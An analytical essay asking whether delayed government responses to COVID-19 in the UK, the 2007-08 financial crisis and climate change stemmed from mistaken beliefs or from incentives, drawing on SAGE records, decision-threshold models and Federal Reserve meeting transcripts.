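# Past crises as evidence on whether collective reasoning failures caused slow responses

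## The question and the three crises

Governments acted late against three of the largest dangers of the past sixty years: COVID-19 in early 2020, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and climate change over several decades. One common explanation is a failure of collective reasoning, in which the people in charge did not know about the danger, underrated it, or could not settle what was true. A rival explanation is that they knew enough and waited anyway, because acting was against their interests, because others would not share the burden, or because they lacked the means. The difference matters for policy because better forecasts mainly help governments that have misjudged the danger.

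The United Kingdom's response in February 2020 shows how hard it can be to tell which explanation is right. *NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions compared with Covid-19* (2020), a paper dated 12 February from the secretariat of the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), set out a scenario in which the virus infected 80 percent of the population, or 52,480,000 people. The *SAGE 11 minutes* (2020) record the group's advice on 27 February that about 1 percent of those infected would die in such a case. Together these figures imply roughly 520,000 deaths, the number given in the secretariat's next comparison, *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions* (2020), valid from 3 March. All four UK governments knew of the 80 percent scenario, yet the measures in place during February were hand-washing advice, some contact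 tracing and self-isolation for certain travellers. Heather Hallett, chair of the public inquiry into the pandemic, called February "a lost month" in her *Module 2 Report*.

Officials could know the 80 percent figure and still think it very unlikely to come true, so their knowing it does not rule out that lack of knowledge was a problem. The figure belonged to a "reasonable worst case", the planners' term for a bad outcome plausible enough to prepare for. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023* (2023) records the opening statement of Hugo Keith, lead counsel to the inquiry, who said that on 30 January civil servants gave the worst case a probability of only 10 percent.

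Even so, 10 percent is a lot. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, testified that on 31 January COBR, the government's crisis committee, signed off a worst case of 820,000 deaths (PoliticsHome, 2023). A 10 percent chance of 820,000 deaths is an expected toll of 82,000, which seems reason enough to hurry whether or not the 10 percent estimate was right. We cannot tell from the planning figures alone whether the people in charge underestimated the risk, did too little about the risk they had estimated, or both.

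The answer also matters for artificial intelligence. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) attributes most of the risk of AI systems seizing control to "unforced errors" by powerful people who do not want that outcome but underestimate its likelihood. It estimates that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve the risk. This estimate assumes that mistaken beliefs are what holds back action.

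### COVID-19, January to March 2020

An email reproduced in BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* shows that news of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan reached British health officials in the first days of January. Keith's chronology covers much of what followed, though it was a guide to evidence that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry had yet to hear, not a set of findings. On 16 January epidemiologists at Imperial College London calculated that Wuhan probably had more than a thousand cases, over ten times the official count. A week later they estimated that each infected person might be infecting two or three others.

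On 25 January Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, wrote to Scotland's chief medical officer. He said a standard model using the World Health Organization's numbers would probably predict that at least half of Scotland would catch the virus over about a year and that the health system would be completely overwhelmed. He stressed that this was based on the organisation's central estimates and was not the worst case, though he also saw good reasons why the outbreak might be milder. On 30 January the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, the UK confirmed its first case, and officials raised their assessment of the current risk to the country from low to moderate.

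On 3 February Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the prime minister, Boris Johnson, that if the virus became a pandemic there was a reasonable chance of 100,000 to 300,000 deaths in the UK. A week later SPI-M-O, the modelling committee that reports to SAGE, thought there was a "realistic probability" that the virus was already spreading within the country. Italy began locking down towns in Lombardy on 21 February. By 2 March the modellers considered sustained transmission in the UK highly likely. The Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report* points out that Johnson did not chair a COBR meeting on the virus until March.

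On 13 March an official at a meeting of scientific advisers wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" in a notepad. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, on 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance and whole households to quarantine, and on 23 March it ordered the first national lockdown. These last two dates matter most for later comparisons.

### The financial crisis, mid-2007 to October 2008

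The financial crisis began with American mortgages. Banks had bundled home loans into securities and sold them around the world, so when house prices fell, it was hard to tell which institutions held the losses. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value the American mortgage assets in them. Banks grew reluctant to lend to one another. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, first responded with emergency credit. Its rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), then cut its main interest rate from 5.25 percent in September 2007 to 2 percent by the end of April 2008. In March 2008 the Fed also helped finance the sale of Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, to JPMorgan Chase.

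The FOMC then left the rate at 2 percent through the summer and kept it there on 16 September, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue fund on 3 October, after the House of Representatives had voted down a first version. On 14 October, fourteen months after BNP Paribas froze its funds, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks to rebuild their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. American officials had acted during those months, and the charge that they were slow is weakest on interest rates. It is stronger on bank capital and on the lack of a plan for a failure as large as Lehman's.

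### Climate change, 1965 to the present

Climate change has no such short timeline. A convenient starting point is 5 November 1965, the date of the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a White House report on pollution with a 23-page appendix on carbon dioxide. Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* describes the appendix as the first official warning on the subject from scientists to policymakers. According to the appendix, continued burning of fossil fuels would "almost certainly cause significant changes" and could harm human beings. President Lyndon Johnson had the report distributed to the public as well as to government agencies, according to Climate Files' *1965 President’s Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*. The panel even suggested special taxes on polluters in general.

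In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed climate science at the request of President Carter's office. According to Climate Files, it concluded that the planet's surface would warm if emissions continued at their current rate. Two United Nations bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the research for governments. In 1992 countries signed a framework treaty that set no binding limits on emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits, but only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still rising in 2024.

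### Kinds of cause

A delay has an *epistemic cause* if the people deciding would have acted sooner with more accurate beliefs and the same incentives. Such causes take several forms, which a leaking roof on a block of flats can illustrate.

*Ignorance* means the people deciding did not know the relevant fact, whether or not someone else did. The owners of the flats do not know that water is pooling in the loft, though a roofer working next door noticed it last spring. British ministers were in something like this position in March 2020. Keith told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the surveillance data were missing more than 90 percent of hospital cases, the equivalent of about two weeks of epidemic growth.

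*Miscalibration* means that they knew of the possibility but gave it a probability or a size that the available evidence did not support. The owners have all seen the damp patch but expect the roof to last another ten years, although the estimate in their own survey is two. The 10 percent estimate of 30 January may be an example, since Woolhouse had used central estimates to forecast a catastrophe five days earlier. This is uncertain because infection of half of Scotland is a milder outcome than infection of 80 percent of the UK, and because Woolhouse wanted more data.

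Facts are *disputed* when groups with a say in the decision publicly disagree about what is true. For example, if half the owners of a building blame a leak on the roof and the other half blame a burst pipe, nobody calls a roofer until they settle the argument. The long American argument over whether human activity was warming the planet is an obvious large-scale example, although people who dispute the facts may also have other reasons for opposing a policy.

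The rival causes can operate even when everyone's beliefs are accurate. A delay has an *incentive cause* if the people deciding would have acted sooner, with the same beliefs, had they borne more of the social costs and benefits. Often they gain personally from waiting. The managing agent knows the roof is failing, but she retires in June and earns a bonus for staying within this year's budget. A trader whose pay depends on this year's profits has a similar reason to keep buying mortgage securities that may collapse next year.

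*Distributive conflict* is a dispute over who pays for a policy and who gains from it. For example, every owner in a block of flats wants the roof mended, but those on the ground floor refuse to pay as much as those at the top. Carbon taxes and bank rescues both cause such disputes.

In a *failure to coordinate*, each owner would gladly pay if sure that the rest would, but nobody wants to pay first. SAGE faced an international version of this problem on 4 February 2020, when its scientists agreed that measures aimed at China by the UK alone would slow the virus only slightly, while several countries acting together could do more. No concerted action followed. The 1965 appendix on carbon dioxide had already described the climate problem as changes "not controllable through local or even national efforts".

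Finally, the owners may vote for the repair and discover that they have no reserve fund and that no roofer is free before winter. They lack *institutional capacity*, which for a government means the laws, staff, stockpiles and procedures that let it act once it has decided to. At the end of January 2020 the UK was about to have a specific test for the virus, but its laboratories could run only 400 to 500 tests a day. Even if the government had changed its mind in February, it could not have introduced mass testing within a week. Weak capacity may still result from a mistaken belief or a poor incentive years earlier, when somebody decided against paying for the laboratories.

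In practice the causes mix. The owner who would pay most for a new roof may be the one who is surest that the problem is a pipe. That is a *motivated belief*, one held partly because it suits a person's interests or identity. Forethought makes the related point that political and self-serving incentives actively distort what people believe. If so, better information may not be enough to correct their beliefs.

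### What counts as slow

A response is fairly called slow if it was slower than what was feasible at the time and justified on the evidence then available. Comparing it with what later proved right is a harsher standard, because people can't act on facts that haven't been discovered. A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) asked for much the same test, namely whether judgments were "reasonable in light of what was known at the time" and of the options open to ministers.

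A response can be slow by one standard but not the other. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepted a modelling estimate that locking down on 16 March instead of 23 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. But whether the government was a week slow depends on what it could have known and done by 16 March.

The evidence in February was mixed, and a minister who read it had some grounds for doubting that drastic measures would be worthwhile. On 3 February the modellers wrote that they expected no single measure to delay a UK epidemic by even a month. On 12 February the SAGE secretariat still saw no definitive evidence of a sustained outbreak outside China. The *SAGE 11 minutes* of 27 February record the group's view that earlier or combined measures would have more effect, but that they would have to last for an extended period and would probably change the shape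 of the epidemic without reducing total infections.

However, a minister can follow scientific advice faithfully and still act later than the evidence warranted, in which case the mistaken belief began with the advisers. China had suspended public transport in Wuhan on 23 January, so there was a working example of strict measures to study, and the inquiry later concluded that the scientists had been wrong to advise against an early lockdown.

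Whether a response was feasible depends on the date from which one counts. In February 2020, the country could have cancelled large events but could not have carried out mass testing. Mass testing might also have been possible if it had built the laboratories years earlier.

The other two episodes require the same care. The National Bureau of Economic Research, whose economists date American business cycles, did not announce until 1 December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. An FOMC member who doubted in spring 2008 that the economy was in recession was wrong, but not necessarily unreasonable. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overstate how predictable an outcome was once it is known, makes that distinction easy to overlook.

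How late governments have been in responding to climate change depends on the starting date. The 1965 warning was that warming "could be deleterious", which justified research and perhaps a modest tax, but hardly the closure of coal plants. Governments are sixty years late counting from 1965, but thirty-five counting from 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for the delay since 1990.

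## How to tell a failure of belief from a failure of incentive

A simple model from weather forecasting helps to separate the two kinds of failure. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on what forecasts are worth to the people who use them, traces the model back to Ångström in 1922. Imagine a council deciding whether to grit its roads tonight. Gritting costs C and, if ice forms, avoids accidents that would have cost L. If the probability of ice is p, gritting pays on average when

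p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

If gritting costs £10,000 and would prevent £100,000 of accidents, the council should grit whenever ice is more than 10 percent likely. This 10 percent is its *action threshold*, the probability of harm above which a decision-maker prefers to act.

The same calculation applies to epidemics and bank failures, with two cautions. L is the loss that acting would avoid, which may be much smaller than the total harm. The expected 82,000 deaths were a reason for drastic measures only if those measures could prevent them, which SAGE doubted. The model also puts every loss on a single scale and assumes the decision-maker cares only about the average result. A government that fears the collapse of its hospitals may reasonably act at a lower probability than C/L.

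An official who decides on the public's behalf also has a personal stake in the decision. Let l be the part of the avoided loss she would feel herself, such as the blame for a disaster she did nothing about. Let c be the harm she would suffer by acting, such as a quarrel with the finance ministry or ridicule over a false alarm. She acts when p × l > c, so her threshold is c/l, which may differ from society's threshold, C/L. If c is 5 and l is 10, she waits until disaster is 50 percent likely, even if society's threshold is 10 percent.

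A threshold can exceed 100 percent. Suppose a country could spend 10 to cut its emissions and prevent climate damage of 100, only 5 of it within its own borders. A government that counted only domestic damage would have a threshold of 10/5, or 200 percent. It would refuse to act even if it were certain of the damage, and climate scientists could change its mind only by raising their estimate of the damage at home.

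Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, worked out how far stakes alone can change a decision. Using forecasts of heavy rain in Devon, they calculated the best warnings for two imaginary people, a member of the public and the forecaster who issues the warning. They counted a red warning on a nearly dry day as a loss of 25 points for the member of the public, for wasted precautions, and 70 for the forecaster, for embarrassment. Giving no warning of a severe downpour was a loss of 100 for each. With identical probabilities, the best rule for the public was to issue a red warning in the three heaviest of eight forecast categories, while the best rule for the forecaster was never to issue one.

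In an earlier draft with slightly different points, *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, the same researchers calculated that the forecaster's rule would miss 25 percent of severe events and a householder's only 3 percent. They invented the points, so these results illustrate a mechanism and do not measure real forecasters' motives. But they also found that the automated tool used by the Met Office, Britain's weather service, behaved much like their imaginary forecaster, producing only one red warning in the winter of 2013–14.

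### Three officials and one mistaken belief

Suppose the evidence supports a 20 percent chance of disaster, but three officials, Amir, Beth and Carl, all believe the chance is 3 percent. Amir would act at 5 percent, Beth at 15 percent and Carl at 50 percent, so none of them acts. If someone convinces them that the chance is 20 percent, Amir and Beth act at once and Carl still waits.

If we changed their incentives instead of their beliefs, all three would share society's threshold of 10 percent. Nobody would act, because their estimate of 3 percent would still be below it. So the mistaken belief, not their incentives, kept Amir and Beth from acting.

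The size of the correction also matters. Raising their estimate from 3 to 4 percent would change nothing, and raising it to 12 percent would lead only Amir to act. A report that prompts no action may have raised estimates too little to push anyone past their threshold, and a stronger report might have worked.

Carl is harder to classify because he would have acted only with both the right figure and better incentives. An investigator who asks what he would have done with just the right figure finds that he would still have waited, and blames his incentives. A colleague who considers only better incentives gets the same result and blames his belief. Both have found something that had to change. But under the definitions of epistemic and incentive causes, which involve changing only one thing at a time, neither seems to have caused his delay.

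The reverse can also happen, where changing either the belief or the incentive would be enough to prompt action. Suppose an official puts the risk at 12 percent and her threshold for acting is 15 percent. She would act if someone corrected her estimate to 20 percent, or if her threshold fell to 10 percent, so the entire delay can be attributed to either cause.

Epidemiologists know this problem well. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the hypothetical example of a cancer that develops each year in 12 of every 100,000 people who both smoke and drink. If they didn't smoke, the rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 75 percent of their cases. If they didn't drink, it would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 67 percent. The shares add up to 142 percent because many cases needed both smoking and alcohol, and those cases are counted twice.

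So showing that incentives mattered a lot in a crisis doesn't show that ignorance mattered little. Rothman and Greenland describe scientists who made this mistake in the 1970s when disputing an estimate that workplace exposures caused up to 40 percent of cancers. The scientists added up the shares for smoking, diet and alcohol and argued that little was left for workplace exposures. A better method is to count each combination of causes separately. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes weights of this kind for diseases, and these weights sum to 100 percent. For government delays, the categories would be cases where better beliefs were enough, cases where better incentives were enough, cases where either would have been enough, and cases like Carl's.

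### When waiting is reasonable

An official whose estimate is already above society's threshold may still have a good reason to wait. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea that keeping a choice open can be valuable in itself. A developer who builds on wild land cannot restore it after learning how much people valued it, so waiting has some value. The OECD defines this *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse, and there is a chance to learn more.

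If a measure costs 10 and would avoid a loss of 100 from a danger that is 20 percent likely, acting today avoids an average loss of 20 at a cost of 10, for a gain of 10. But if a test next week will settle whether the danger is real, and the measure would work just as well then, the government can wait and pay for the measure only if the danger is real. Waiting has a 20 percent chance of gaining 90, or 18 on average, so it is better than acting today even though 20 percent is twice the threshold.

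Delay usually does some damage, though. If a week's wait means that the measure avoids only half the loss, waiting gains 20 percent of 40, or 8, and the government should act today. More generally, let D be the extra harm that a delay would allow if the danger is real. Acting now beats waiting for a decisive test when

p × D > (1 − p) × C.

The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected waste from a false alarm. In this example, the government should wait for the test unless D is more than 40.

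Doctors make a similar choice when they decide whether to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives formulas for two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should leave the patient untreated if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and test first if it is in between. A government that claims to be in the middle range ought to be able to name its test, because a delay has no option value if nobody is gathering information.

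In an epidemic, D grows quickly. If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about five. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in European countries doubled about every three days before restrictions began to work, with national averages between 2.2 and 4.3 days. Most early publications had put the doubling time at five to seven days, which would make a week's delay multiply infections by only 2 to 2.6. An official who relied on those publications would have greatly underestimated how many infections a delay would add. A seemingly patient decision to wait for evidence can therefore rest on a mistaken belief about how fast infections are growing.

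Pellis and colleagues also found that the effects of distancing measures typically took at least nine days to appear in the data, during which cases could grow eightfold. A government that tried mild measures first and waited to see the results was taking a large risk.

Even so, a week's delay does not always multiply deaths by five. Hallett reported that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, whereas a fivefold difference would imply 80 percent. Part of the gap is probably due to the advice of 16 March, which had already slowed the spread before the lockdown began.

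Governments can also pay to learn faster. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* describes a simulated outbreak in which a government adjusts restrictions as it measures new cases. Cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to 2 reduced total cases by 80 percent, with slightly lighter restrictions on average.

Climate change is much slower, and one more year of study costs comparatively little, although the cost adds up over decades.

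### Beliefs that serve the believer

So far the model has treated an official's belief and her incentives as separate, but they aren't separate when beliefs are motivated. *Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) models how a whole group can come to deny bad news. Everyone in the group works on a joint project and receives the same signal about its prospects. If the signal is bad, each member can accept it and stop, or explain it away and carry on. Members who accept it make better decisions. But people also enjoy hope and suffer from dread while they wait for the outcome, so denial brings an immediate reward.

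How tempting denial is depends on what everyone else does. A trader whose colleagues keep buying bad mortgages can't admit that the mortgages are bad without also admitting that her colleagues are sinking the bank, along with her job and pension. Their denial makes the truth more painful, so she is more likely to join them. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". The effect reverses when colleagues' optimism does good, as it might in a sports team, because it makes bad news easier to face.

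Bénabou derives a condition for when a group could settle into either shared realism or shared denial. Let q be the initial probability of good news, let the project be worth G if the news is good and −B if it is bad, and let w be the weight of other people's choices in each member's payoff. Both outcomes are possible, for some strength of hope and dread, when

(1 − q) × (G + B) < w × B.

If good news is 80 percent likely and both G and B are 10, the left side is 4 and the right side is 10w. Whenever w is above 0.4, the same people with the same news can either fall into collective denial or avoid it. They need not be stupid or badly informed. In a hierarchy, where a boss's choices affect subordinates more than theirs affect the boss, subordinates tend to copy the boss's realism or denial.

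Some experimental evidence supports the basic assumption. Bénabou cited a 2011 study by Mayraz, who assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price and rewarded them for predicting that price accurately. Their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain. A laboratory game differs greatly from a cabinet meeting, however, and Bénabou acknowledged that no formal study had yet examined motivated thinking across a whole firm or market.

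In Bénabou's model, worse news sometimes shocks a group back into realism, but it can also push a realistic group into denial when the members' fates are closely tied. Officials in denial would have acted sooner with accurate beliefs, so their delay counts as a failure of belief. But their incentives would have kept distorting their beliefs, so changing their stakes, or letting people with no stake make the forecasts, is a more promising remedy than giving them better information.

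People can also avoid bad news before it arrives. Bénabou points out that many people refuse HIV tests even when the results are anonymous. An official may be more calculating in her *strategic ignorance*, because a study in her files would prove that she knew about the danger and increase the blame for doing nothing. The best evidence of strategic ignorance is that someone refused relevant information offered at little cost.

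Sometimes decision-makers are sincere, and the problem lies in the incentives of the people who inform them. Economou and colleagues warn that forecasters may adjust their warnings according to what they themselves stand to lose. A minister who receives a forecast distorted in this way has a false belief but no bad motive. Better information would have changed his response, but getting it would have required changing the forecaster's incentives first.

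### What to look for

Kling's *Knowledge vs. Incentives* reproduces a comment in which James Hamilton suggested a test for the bankers of 2005 and 2006. If a banker would have made the same decisions even had she known exactly how her bonuses, stock options and career would turn out, the basic problem was her incentives.

This is close to the right question, but perfect foresight is too generous a standard. Carl, who would act only if he saw at least a 50 percent chance of disaster, would act if he knew that disaster was certain, so Hamilton's test would attribute his inaction to his beliefs. But the evidence available to him supported only a 20 percent chance, which was too low for him to act. A fairer test is whether people would have acted on the best estimate available to them at the time.

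Nobody can rerun 2005 with better-informed bankers, so investigators have to look for indirect signs. The three explanations lead us to expect different ones:

| Evidence | Mistaken belief | Bad incentives | Motivated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private talk | As calm as public statements | More worried than public statements | Calm, especially among those with most to lose |
| Personal bets | In line with the official view | Officials protect themselves while policy waits | In line with the official view, even at a loss |
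| Variation across places | Places with better information act first | With equal information, places where leaders pay less for acting go first | With equal information, beliefs differ according to stakes |
| New information | Action soon follows | Little happens until costs or blame shift | People explain it away until their stakes change |

Private emails and minutes are the most direct evidence of what people believed. If an official wrote in January that a catastrophe was likely, we can rule out ignorance in her case. But one such email does not show what probability she had in mind, or whether anyone with power read it. Minutes that express little concern are harder to interpret. Officials who expect publication may leave out their doubts, and a group in denial would sound as calm as one that was honestly mistaken.

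Personal bets are harder to fake because they cost money. The managers who packaged mortgages into securities bought homes for themselves during the housing boom, which suggests they did not secretly expect a crash. Kling adds that the industry's incentives may have selected people who believed in the boom, in which case sincere belief and bad incentives both contributed. Precautions are weaker evidence than bets. A minister who buys a box of masks in February is not necessarily hiding anything from the public, because masks are cheap enough to be worth buying even if she thinks a disaster is only 1 percent likely.

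Comparisons between countries can reveal what made some governments faster than others, but they tend to miss causes that all the governments shared. Rothman and Greenland give the example of chickens whose legs turn yellow only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees only one breed's legs turn yellow and concludes that the cause is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible breed, feeds some of the birds white corn, and concludes that the cause is diet. Similarly, a researcher who compares countries with the same information will tend to credit their institutions, while one who follows a single government through a month of news will tend to credit information.

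The most useful evidence comes from cases where officials' knowledge changes but their incentives don't. If officials come to accept that a risk is 20 percent and still do nothing, even though they would gain nothing by waiting to learn more, their threshold for acting must be above 20 percent. Such cases are rare outside experiments, because dramatic news usually changes incentives too. When Italy locked down its first towns in February 2020, British ministers gained evidence about the virus and a precedent that probably made restrictions less risky to propose. A government that acted soon after such an event may have learned something, or may only have found it safer to act on what it already knew.

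## What Federal Reserve meeting transcripts show about 2007 and 2008

The Federal Reserve has published an unusually full record of what its officials said to one another during the financial crisis. Its rate-setting committee, the FOMC, meets eight times a year, and staff transcribe the discussion word for word. The Fed releases the transcripts about five years later, so those from 2008 became public in February 2014. Up to seven governors and the presidents of the Fed's twelve regional banks take part, though only five of the presidents vote at a time. Ben Bernanke chaired the committee throughout the crisis.

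However, members have known since 1993 that the public would eventually read their words, so the transcripts are not a fully private record. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement after that. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that publication made less experienced members more disciplined in debate but more conformist.

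The meetings are fairly stiff. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor quoted on the economics website VoxEU, wrote that each member "spoke for about five minutes, then gave way to the next speaker". At one meeting, Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed, used a mildly rude acronym and asked for a more polite spelling in the transcript.

Self-interest is the motive a transcript is least likely to reveal. A member who opposed a measure because it might hurt his chances of a job on Wall Street would be very unlikely to say so in the meeting. Expressions of alarm are easier to trust, because anyone who predicted a disaster that never came would look foolish when the transcript was published five years later.

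### August 2007

On 7 August 2007, two days before BNP Paribas froze its funds, the committee voted unanimously to keep its main interest rate at 5.25 percent. In the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2007) that day, members acknowledged volatile markets and tighter credit, but they still expected moderate growth and were not yet convinced that inflation was coming down.

Committee members had been about as calm in private as in public. According to the news report *Fed Put Inflation Skepticism Above Credit Concern, Minutes Show* (2007), staff economists gave the committee lower growth forecasts, and members recognised that strains in financial markets threatened the expansion. They still thought continued moderate growth was the most likely outcome and decided to "watch the situation carefully".

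Ten days later the Fed cut the rate at which it lends directly to banks. In its *FOMC statement* (2007) of 17 August, the committee judged that the risks to growth had "increased appreciably". The news had changed in those ten days but officials' pay and legal powers had not, which suggests that mistaken beliefs caused the earlier inaction. The evidence is not conclusive, because a market panic also makes a rate cut easier to defend.

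### December 2007

The committee had already cut its main rate by 0.75 percentage points when it met on 11 December. The recession turned out to have begun that month. In the transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 11, 2007*, William Dudley, who managed the Fed's market operations in New York, explains how mortgage losses were reaching the banks.

The link was a security called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). Banks assembled CDOs from the riskier slices of many mortgage securities, then sliced them again so that the top slices would lose money only if many of the underlying ones failed together. Dudley explained why that could now happen. If subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with weak credit, lost an average of 10 percent, with losses ranging from 5 to 15 percent, many of the slices inside a CDO would survive. If the average loss were 15 percent,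 most of them would fail at once.

Dudley cited a study by the Swiss bank UBS that assumed subprime losses of about 11 percent. The safest slices of the riskier CDOs lost almost nothing at that level, but they lost about half their value if mortgage losses were 50 percent higher. Banks were already writing down these securities, which reduced their capital. Still, Dudley thought fear was diminishing and that "we may have finally defined the broad dimensions of the crisis".

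David Stockton, the Fed's chief forecaster, presented the staff's outlook next. He expected the economy to grow by 1¼ percent in 2008 and to avoid a recession. When asked about bank losses, he said the staff's standard models had "very rudimentary financial transmission mechanisms". His team had so adjusted the forecast by hand, lowering the level of GDP by about a quarter of a percentage point to account for the extra financial turmoil since October. He said the adjustment involved a lot of guesswork outside housing.

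Members reacted to these briefings very differently. Janet Yellen, president of the San Francisco Fed, said the possibilities of a credit crunch and a recession seemed "all too real" and cited a survey of private forecasters that put the odds of recession at about 40 percent. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed noted that the staff were predicting two consecutive quarters of growth below 1 percent. The staff had rarely made such a forecast before, and when they had, a recession had often been close or already under way.

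Frederic Mishkin, a governor, thought the probability of recession was nearing 50 percent. He described how falling house prices would make mortgage securities harder to value, which would disrupt lending, weaken the economy and push house prices down further.

Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed, by contrast, quoted one of his directors as saying that the crunch on Wall Street had not reached Main Street. Thomas Hoenig of Kansas City worried that cutting rates while prices were rising would unsettle people's expectations of inflation. Fisher had heard that Wal-Mart had accepted a 5.5 percent price increase from the snack maker Frito-Lay, and he thought the staff were understating inflation.

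Marketplace's *Fed transcripts from 2007 show divided board* (2013) quotes the economist Justin Wolfers, who was startled by the divide among people "all looking at the same data". But the regional presidents also had their own sources, and Yellen and Fisher may each have been generalising from what local businesses told them. Yellen's district included California and Nevada, where the housing bust was among the worst in the country, while house prices were still rising in Fisher's district, centred on Texas.

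The committee cut the rate by a quarter of a point, to 4.25 percent. Rosengren voted against because he wanted half a point. Mishkin had argued for half a point and Dennis Lockhart of Atlanta also preferred it, but a count of formal dissents would miss both because Mishkin voted with the majority and Lockhart had no vote that year.

Inflation was prominent among the reasons members gave for the smaller cut. Charles Evans of Chicago also wanted to see how a new lending programme worked. The Fed was about to auction emergency loans to banks, and it had agreed to supply $24 billion to the European and Swiss central banks so that they could lend dollars too. Evans expected to know more by the end of January, and having a specific test and date made this a better reason for waiting than most. He and Fisher also feared that a larger cut would make investors think the Fed had worse news than they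 did.

Fisher also said that public scrutiny of the Fed would be intense in the coming election year and that he preferred "just to stay out of the way". He doubted that the committee could easily reverse a cut that proved too large. Evans replied that the committee had raised rates during the 2000 and 2004 elections and that he was not really concerned. Fisher's remarks are some direct evidence that an institutional interest affected a member's advice, though his fear of inflation would probably have led him to the same position.

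Officials who put the chance of recession at 40 or 50 percent knew there was a danger. Their larger mistake was to underestimate how severe it could be. Even Mishkin thought the worst likely outcome was a recession that was "reasonably severe, though not a disaster", partly because he believed that banks had good balance sheets. This miscalibration affected the alarmed members as well as the calm ones.

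The public heard much less about the risk of recession. In the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2007) of 11 December, the committee acknowledged slower growth and greater financial strains but said its rate cuts should help promote moderate growth. This gap does not necessarily show bad incentives, because a central bank that announces its fears may start the panic it is trying to prevent.

Bernanke also acted on the worry fairly soon. The Federal Reserve transcript of a conference call on 9 January 2008 shows that he told members they needed to be more proactive in managing risk. The committee cut the rate to 3 percent by the end of that month.

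### The day after Lehman failed

Conditions seemed to improve after the rescue of Bear Stearns. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Meeting of June 24-25, 2008*, Dudley reported that markets had become more resilient to bad news. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, and the committee met the next morning.

Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released* reproduces the opening pages of the transcript. The meeting started late, and Bernanke explained that Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, was absent because of growing concerns about the insurance company AIG. Dudley reported that American stocks fell about 4½ percent on Monday. The Fed had put $70 billion into the money markets that day and another $50 billion on Tuesday morning. Bernanke asked for authority to lend dollars through foreign central banks, preferably without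 a limit. Everyone in the room evidently knew that the financial system was in serious trouble.

Their expectations for the economy were much milder. According to Treasury & Risk's *How Quantitative Easing Came to Be* (2014), Stockton saw no significant change in the outlook, and Bernanke defended the cuts the committee had already made. The staff had lowered their growth forecast for 2009, as BBVA's *FOMC Minutes September 16th 2008* (2008) notes, but they expected growth slightly above the economy's long-run potential in 2010.

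Timing explains some of this. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Alternatives* (2008), the staff paper on the interest rate options, is dated 11 September, four days before Lehman's bankruptcy.

Hoenig urged his colleagues to look beyond the immediate crisis because "we also have an inflation issue", according to transcript quotations on ForexLive. Rosengren disagreed, listing the failure of one investment bank, the forced merger of another, the trouble at AIG and at the largest savings bank, and the collapse of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. He doubted that unemployment would level off where the staff assumed.

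BuzzFeed's *Fed Transcripts Reveal Who Knew 2008 Was Going To Be A Disaster* reports that Rosengren supported a quarter-point cut. But the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008) do not list him among that year's voting members, who voted unanimously to hold the rate at 2 percent. In the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008), they predicted a few weak quarters followed by moderate growth. The economy shrank at an annual rate of 8.3 percent in the last quarter of the year.

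The decision to hold the rate probably did little damage by itself. On Monday the overnight rate between banks had risen as high as 6 percent and then fallen almost to zero, although the committee's target was 2 percent. Cutting the target to 1.75 percent would not have calmed that market. Emergency credit mattered more, and on the evening of the meeting the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

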